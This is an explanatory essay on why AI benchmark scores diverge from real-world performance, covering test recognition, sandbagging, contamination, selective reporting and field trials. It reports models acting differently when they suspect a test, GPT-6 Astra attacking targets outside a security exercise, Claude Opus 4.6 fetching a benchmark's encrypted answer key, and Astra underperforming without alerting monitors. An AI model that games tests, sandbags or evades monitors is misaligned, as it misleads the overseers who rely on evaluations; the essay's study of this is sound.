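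The two measures were almost unrelated on individual prompts, so a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one. Activations can mislead in the other direction, because they can contain information that the model never uses.

The count of remarks about testing also depends heavily on the scoring scale. When GPT-5.4 scored the responses of the fully trained Olmo models from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 3, the share scoring above zero rose from 3–6% to 57–67%. Heidari and colleagues say that their conclusions hold on either scale. That may be true of the weak link with activations, but a rate that can rise tenfold with the scale is a poor measure of how often these models consider being tested.

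Developers report rates for commercial models in *system cards*, the safety reports published with new models. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra continue it while another model simulated the tools. A separate organisation, Apollo Research, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. The table shows how often the models' written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test.

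| Model | Setting | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Imitated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Imitated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

The rate in the original coding conversations was 0.76%, but older models had written most or all of those. Astra's higher rate could come from flaws in the imitation or from a habit of suspecting tests even in real use. The imitation was fairly convincing, at least to GPT-5.6 Sol. When Sol had to pick the real version from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's imitated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean Sol could not tell them apart.

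A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned a possible test in 1.1% of turns, while in another 6.5% only its activations suggested that it had recognised one. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a user grew dependent on the model for emotional support over a simulated conversation lasting many months, and the model kept steering them towards friends and a therapist. Software that translates activations into words described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated" long before the model mentioned that possibility in its reasoning. Anthropic chose such transcripts because they looked concerning, so they cannot show how common this is, and the translations may be wrong.

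### How recognition turns into error

Recognising a test distorts a score only if the model performs differently as a result. If the belief has the same effect wherever it occurs, the error it adds is:

error from recognition = (share of tests taken for tests − share of real use taken for tests) × effect of the belief on the score

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 20 percentage points more often when it believes it is being tested. If it believes this in half of all tests and a tenth of real conversations, the test will overstate its refusal rate in use by (0.5 − 0.1) × 20, or 8 percentage points. If it suspects a test equally often in both settings, there is no error, however often that is. Apollo's 50.6% is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

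### Changes in conduct

The best evidence that recognising a test affects a model comes from measures of conduct, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests or deceives its users. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Heidari and colleagues review several experiments on this effect. Aranguri and Bloom found that remarks about being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models secretly break rules less often. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such remarks into the reasoning of open models and found little effect.

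Nayan and colleagues varied what they told 35 open models about 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The first drop is consistent with models behaving better under observation, but the second was slightly larger.

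These averages do not support the paper's conclusion that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in use, because telling the models that the stakes were real made them at least as careful as telling them about a grader. Another of the paper's experiments suggests the opposite. Shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B towards "test" made it comply with more harmful requests, and shifting them towards "real use" made it comply with fewer, by up to 7.5 points. The models that were best at recognising tests were also the least affected by how a request was framed (a correlation of −0.79).

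Recognising a test could plausibly make a model behave worse, because it may treat an action as harmless if it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in OpenAI's system card, put GPT-6 Astra in simulated security challenges where the internet seemed to be accidentally reachable. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The institute could not tell whether this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger.

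Recent system cards suggest that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In the simulated coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer, so its remarks about testing do not explain its better record. Recognising tests without mentioning them could still explain some of the difference.

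Some testers decline to draw conclusions when a model recognises most of the scenarios as tests. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often mentioned being tested and Apollo had little time. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had recognised all three types of scenario as tests.

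### Changes in capability scores

There is much less evidence that recognising a test changes what a model can do on it. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of paired safety and capability tasks, on which models responded more to signs of a safety test than to signs of a capability test. In principle, a model that recognises a capability test could try harder, underperform on purpose, or use its knowledge of the test to find the answers.

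A model that recognises a test might try harder, as people do when they know they are being measured, for example in the price-search experiment described earlier. It might reason for longer or check its work more often, and its score would then overstate how well it performs in everyday use. None of the studies of recognition described here measured such an increase in effort. Any increase may also be smaller than in people, because boredom and tiredness are much of the reason people hold back effort, and a model has no obvious equivalent of either.

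Claude Opus 4.6 exploited BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On a few questions, after ordinary searching had failed, the model inferred that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and tried to get the answer from the encrypted answer key. Heidari and colleagues report that it succeeded twice and failed another 16 times. Two extra correct answers would raise its score by less than 0.2 percentage points, a negligible effect. But answers obtained this way are not evidence that a model can research a question, and a model that did this more often could raise its score a lot.

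### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers could release a model with too few safeguards if it hides such an ability. A model might also sandbag because someone trained it to fail these tests.

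Models can underperform when they have a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with old attempts to teach apes language, describes two early experiments. In the first, a model was told to answer wrongly if the right answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. In the second, a model was given the goal of advancing mathematics and told that nobody would deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

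The first experiment shows only that a model can follow an instruction to fail. The second is more informative because the model itself concluded that it should fail, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason. Neither shows how often a model would underperform in an ordinary test, where nobody has given it a motive.

Psychologists have long had to identify people who fake poor results, for instance to exaggerate the effects of an injury. One method uses questions with two options. Someone who knows none of the answers should get about half right by guessing. The chance of getting 35 or fewer right out of 100 is about 0.2%, so someone who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

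*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested whether below-chance scores reveal deliberate failure in small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour an option in a particular position rather than avoid the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks the first option will score at about chance, just like one that knows nothing. A score well below chance is therefore good evidence of deliberate failure, but a score at chance does not rule it out.

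Testers can also check transcripts for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic had a model grade 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities in Claude Mythos 5.1, including 500 from a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. In the strangest one, the model made an error calling a tool and then produced gibberish.

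Anthropic's audit, which the company calls lightweight, found no sandbagging in 800 samples. If the grader could recognise every case, that result would make a rate above about 0.4% unlikely. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. The audit is therefore good evidence against open or clumsy sandbagging, but weaker evidence against skilled sandbagging.

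## How practice, leaked questions and selective reporting raise scores

Most of the conditions described so far can make a score too low. A score can also be too high if the test-taker has practised on similar questions, seen the actual ones, or published only the best of several results. Psychologists have studied how practice affects people's test scores for decades.

### Retaking a test

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took a cognitive ability test more than once, with 134,436 participants. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average. Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues express this gain in percentiles in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*. An applicant at the 50th percentile on the first attempt would reach the 60th on the second and the 71st on the third, which could easily turn a rejection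 into a job offer.

Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report that practising sample questions raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and that coaching, which usually includes such practice, raises them by 0.33 to 0.64. People who retake an identical test gain about 0.4, compared with a little over 0.2 on an alternate version. But if the alternate version changes only superficial details of the questions, the gain is often almost as large as on an identical test. This suggests that people remember how to solve a type of question more than they remember particular answers.

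Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, list three possible causes of higher scores on a retest. The person's ability may have grown, in which case both scores are accurate. The person may be calmer and more familiar with the test, in which case the first score was too low and the second is more accurate. Or the person may have learned tricks that work only on this test, in which case the second score is too high.

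The evidence mostly favours test-specific skill as the reason scores rise with practice. Sommer and Arendasy report that familiarising people with a test reduces their anxiety but hardly changes their scores, so nerves and confusion probably explain little of the gain. They also report that people improve in the narrow skills they practised but not in general ability. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, studied 941 candidates in a high-stakes test. Retest scores depended less on general ability and more on memory than first scores did, and they no longer predicted the outcome that first scores had predicted. Other studies that Sommer and Arendasy review found no such change in what the test measured, so retest scores can still be useful in some cases.

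Practice also raises the scores of high-ability people most. An older meta-analysis that Schleicher and colleagues cite found gains of 0.17 standard deviations for people of low ability, 0.40 for medium and 0.80 for high. If only half the applicants have practised a test, the most able of that half therefore gain the largest unearned advantage.

### How test questions get into training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages and many benchmarks are on the web. Developers usually try to remove test questions by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that a paraphrased question escapes this filter, and that a model can also learn from datasets derived from the benchmark.

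A more careful check compares meanings as well as words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks that amounted to the same problem. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because they have no access to the training data.

Researchers can check for leaked questions by giving a model the start of a test question and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. A model that does so has almost certainly seen the text, but this does not show how much seeing it raised the model's score. Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets.

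The size of the gap depends on how good the model already is. Suppose it can solve a share *s* of new questions, and it remembers the answers to a share *m* of the old ones, whether or not it could have solved them. Then:

score on old questions = s + m × (1 − s)

Remembering answers raises a model's score only on questions it would otherwise have missed. A model that remembers 20% of the answers gains 10 points if it can solve half the questions, but only 1 point if it can solve 95% of them.

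### New questions for an old benchmark

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known comparison of this kind in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates GSM8K, without using language models. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. So differences in difficulty or style would not explain why a model did much worse on GSM1k.

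Some models from 2024 did up to 8 percentage points worse, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models showed little or no drop. A drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model means little, because chance alone moves the difference between two tests of this length by about 1.6 points when accuracy is near 80%.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to filter the data for only one model. The formula above also supports the second explanation. A strong model may have seen every question and still show no gap, so the absence of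 a gap is evidence that the score is about right but not that the training data was clean.

They also measured how predictable each model found the GSM8K text:

predictability = (1/c) × sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

Here c is the number of characters in the question, and p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Models tend to give higher probabilities to the tokens of questions they have seen. Models for which the old questions were more predictable also tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although the text was not especially predictable for it. The text was more predictable for the Llemma models, and a few GSM8K problems are known to be in their training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Leaked questions therefore explain only part of the inflation.

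### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Leaks matter more on tasks that a model could hardly solve without them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having engineers screen out faulty tasks, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

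OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons that would push scores in opposite directions. The first is that many of the remaining tasks were still faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention, and so reject correct fixes | 35.5% |
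| Tests check for extra features that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Any serious fault | 59.4% |

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except these flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks, which o3 could solve consistently.

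Second, models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many tasks leaked. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

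The two problems are worse together. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description. A skilled programmer would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that had memorized the original fix would pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, the model recalled a setting that the project had added in a later version. The tests required this setting, but the description did not mention it.

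Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, so memory may not explain all 31. But if the remaining gains could come from memory, the benchmark is no longer much use for comparing the best models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

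### Training on tasks shaped like the benchmark

A developer can raise a model's score without training it on any of the test questions. If a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about school subjects, the developer can train the model on thousands of other such questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They do not consider it malpractice, but it makes scores hard to compare, because some models have had much more of this practice than others.

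Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test, much as an examiner might give all candidates the same coaching. They found that newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but that this advantage disappeared once all the models had trained on the same relevant examples. The adjustment also removed most cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Smaller models had apparently scored poorly more because they lacked practice with the task than because they lacked the ability it was meant to measure.

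This is good evidence that the older comparison mismeasured how efficiently newer models learn. The newer models' scores may still be accurate for users, who receive the model as the developer trained it. Someone with exam-style questions will get better answers from the model that had more practice.

The clearest sign that a model was trained to suit a benchmark is that its score there rises much faster than its scores on other tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. As the share of these conversations in the training data rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but their performance on other tasks benefited little.

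LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That is fair, but the experiment still shows how much practice can raise one score while leaving others almost unchanged.

### Reporting the best of many results

A developer can also raise a score without improving the model, by testing several variants and publishing the best result. Suppose each of ten variants would answer 80% of an endless supply of questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores will scatter around 80% by chance. The typical size of this scatter, the *standard error*, is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

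Any one score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above the true value. If the ten scores vary independently, the chance that all ten are below that limit is 0.933¹⁰, or almost exactly one half. So the best of the ten will be more than 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time, and on average it will be 1.54 standard errors too high.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Average best score (true ability 80%) |
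|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 82.5% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 82.8% |

A developer can raise an AI system's reported score by trying many prompts and reporting only the best result, just as a person can raise their exam score by retaking the test and submitting only the higher mark.

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less by chance. If their scores correlate at ρ, the expected excess in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.56, the best of ten scores is about 1 standard error too high, compared with 1.5 for independent variants. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that a lead must meet the same statistical threshold after testing 27 related variants as after testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending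 on how alike the related variants are.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average over six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance, even if nobody had tested hidden variants. Selective reporting can therefore change which model ranks first, but even without it, most gaps between neighbours on that leaderboard were weak evidence that one model was better than the other.

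### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unnamed model variants on Chatbot Arena just before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Developers could test models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while LMArena, which runs it, was defending its own product.

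Chatbot Arena estimates a score for each model from its wins and losses. The formula resembles the one from educational testing given earlier, with an opponent in place of a question:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^−(A's score − B's score)/400)

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. Identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. But that doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose which of two scores to publish benefits from chance differences between them.

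The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which private testing adds about 100 points with ten variants, according to one passage, or about 50 points with 20, according to another. LMArena says the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the formula above, a 100-point gain would imply that a model wins 64% of votes against an equally good one, and an 11-point gain would imply 51.6%.

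LMArena's lower figure seems closer to the effect of luck alone. In the simulation, the variants differed in real ability, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, at least as Arena's voters judge it. LMArena argues that helping developers find better models is good. It also points out that the effect of luck shrinks as new people vote. If the chosen model collects as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it, the bias should fall by about half. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. A benchmark with fixed questions has no such correction, so a lucky score can remain for years.

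Llama 4's first score on the LMArena leaderboard belonged to a different model from the one that people could download, a problem that more votes could not fix. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version that Meta had released for download.

### When preparing for a test builds real skill

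Training for a test can improve the skill being tested as well as the score. A mechanic who spends a month practising for a work-sample test on gearboxes will be better at repairing them. The same can be true of models. Phi-2 did 6 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Its developers had taught it a good deal of arithmetic, whatever they did to raise its GSM8K score.

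Preparation is more likely to build useful skill when the test covers most of what the work requires. For example, training a model to fix thousands of varied software bugs may both raise its benchmark score and make it more useful to programmers.

Different causes of a higher score predict different results on later tests.

| Cause of the gain | New questions of the same kind | A different test of the same ability |
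|---|---|---|
| Remembered answers | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Lucky choice among variants | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Practice with this kind of question | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| Broader skill | Gain remains | Gain remains |

Suppose that after new training a model gains 10 points on a benchmark, 8 on new questions of the same kind, and 3 on a test that measures the same ability in another form. If the tests are equally difficult and equally sensitive to improvement, about 2 of the 10 points came from memory or luck, 5 from practice with the question type, and 3 from broader skill. To tell memory from luck, a tester can check whether the model can complete the benchmark questions from their opening words.

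GSM1k can't separate practice from broader skill, because its problems deliberately have the same form as GSM8K's. A model that did equally well on both might still fail when it has to take the numbers from a messy invoice. The 5 points from practice are still useful to some users. A tutoring company whose pupils bring it grade-school word problems would benefit from all 8 points that remained on the new questions, while an accounting firm might benefit from only 3.

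## How benchmark scores compare with results in real use

The accounting firm in that example would have to try the model on its own invoices to learn how much the benchmark gain would help. Researchers who want to measure a test's error also need results for the same system both in the test and in use, and few studies have both. Most studies that come close find that tests overestimate how well AI systems will do, but the gap varies too widely for a single correction to fit.

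### Medical advice from a chatbot

The closest comparison comes from a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models alone and then with members of the public using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on what each patient should do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient should consider.

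In 2024, researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever the person would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
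| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The test with the full text overestimated how often people would name a relevant condition by at least 60 percentage points. About 26 points of that gap arose because the model never mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation. Most of the rest arose because the model mentioned one but the participant left it out of the final answer.

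Participants often told the model too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. The models also responded inconsistently. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

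Participants were little better at picking out the models' good suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant.

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people using models. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the others would have. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. So a model that could name a relevant condition 19 times in 20 gave its users no measurable help, and may have distracted them from better sources.

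Some of the 60-point gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and a model working alone may have listed more conditions than participants, who averaged 1.33. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25. They had less reason to concentrate than someone in pain, and they could not check how they felt when the model asked a question. But everyone in the trial had these disadvantages, so they don't explain why the people without a chatbot did better. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

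Doctors have similar trouble using AI systems. In one experiment the researchers cite, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and worse than the system alone. In another, language models helped physicians only marginally with diagnosis, and the models alone did better than the physicians using them.

Patients usually give a partial case history, and drawing out the rest is a large part of a doctor's work. A medical exam supplies a complete and orderly history, so it doesn't test this part of a model's ability to advise patients. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually scored above the pass mark of 60%. For several scenarios, they scored over 80% on the matching questions, but fewer than 20% of participants answered the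 scenario correctly.

Replacing the participants with another language model did not fix this. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. When GPT-4o's simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing the level of care, its human users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and three models are too few to tell whether the exam would at least rank models correctly.

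### Programmers who expected to save time

A model can do well on a test and still fail to help people who are already good at the work or who lose time checking its output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at the research organisation METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

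The programmers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI than without it. Before the trial, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Many people had expected a speed-up because models available at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The trial does not contradict those scores, because they measure what a model can do alone, while the trial measured the difference the model made to people who knew their projects very well. Newcomers to a project might have gained more. The slowdown could also have been slight, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

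These mistaken beliefs matter beyond this study because much of the evidence about AI at work comes from asking people how much time they save. The programmers had just finished the tasks and were still wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers (from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that some people have reported the 18% figure as a proven productivity gain. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

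The main reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

An experiment can understate the benefit of AI if programmers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 tasks out of 100 and makes no difference to the other 60, and all of them take equally long by hand. The true saving is 20%. If the programmers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment includes only 20 of those and all 60 of the others, and the measured saving is 12.5%.

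TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found some support for this. AI saved about 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. If AI would have shortened the tasks they held back even more, the experiment missed the largest gains. Time had also become hard to measure because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

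A field trial therefore has its own test conditions. The first trial is good evidence about those programmers and those tools in early 2025, but the second mostly shows that the same design no longer works.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

One reason for the first result may be that code can pass automated tests and still need a lot of work. In an open-source project, *maintainers* decide whether to accept each proposed change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

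The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or standards change, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the code's pass rate on the benchmark's tests (35 points lower without the adjustment). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had style problems, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Others did not solve the problem or broke something else.

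The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. If they also accept bad code at a rate *f*, then the share *q* of a model's changes that are really good satisfies:

observed acceptance = 0.68 × q + f × (1 − q)

If maintainers never accept a bad change (*f* = 0), an observed rate of 34% gives a *q* of 50%, which matches METR's figure. If they wrongly accept one bad change in ten (*f* = 0.1), *q* is only 41%, and the benchmark overestimates by more than METR reports.

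Other features of the study make the models look worse than they would in practice. The human changes had already been reviewed and revised, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the style problems. However, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests that a real project would have asked for.

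The gap may also have been growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Among only the models that led the field at release, it shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

SWE-bench also rejects some correct fixes. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. METR found this fault in only one of the 27 problems it checked, far fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest. But the sample is small, and the true rate could be close to one in five. An unfair test also isn't always the cause of a failure, since the model's code may have been wrong anyway. The benchmark can reject good code on some tasks and accept bad code on others, and a model's total score does not show how often each happens.

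Private company code may be even harder. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 completed 38.8% of attempts at tasks from companies' own software, in areas such as billing and tax. But there were only ten tasks, and a company that sells evaluations chose them, so the figure is weak evidence about company software in general.

### Freelance commissions

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance commissions, including floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

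When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 projects.

Better models account for only part of this rise. In July the testers also used a stronger setup, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had $50, because Fable 5 cost more per token. The models of 2025 would probably have scored higher with this setup, but nobody has rerun them to see by how much.

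The low scores of 2025 on the Remote Labor Index looked startling beside other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out just before the index, passed the tests on about two-thirds of the programming tasks in METR's sample. The gap between two-thirds and 2.5% doesn't measure the error of either test, because their tasks and pass marks differ. METR's sample consists of small code repairs, with an average of 17 changed lines in the human versions, while the index includes 3D modelling and video. An AI system that did every project almost as well as the professional would score zero on the index.

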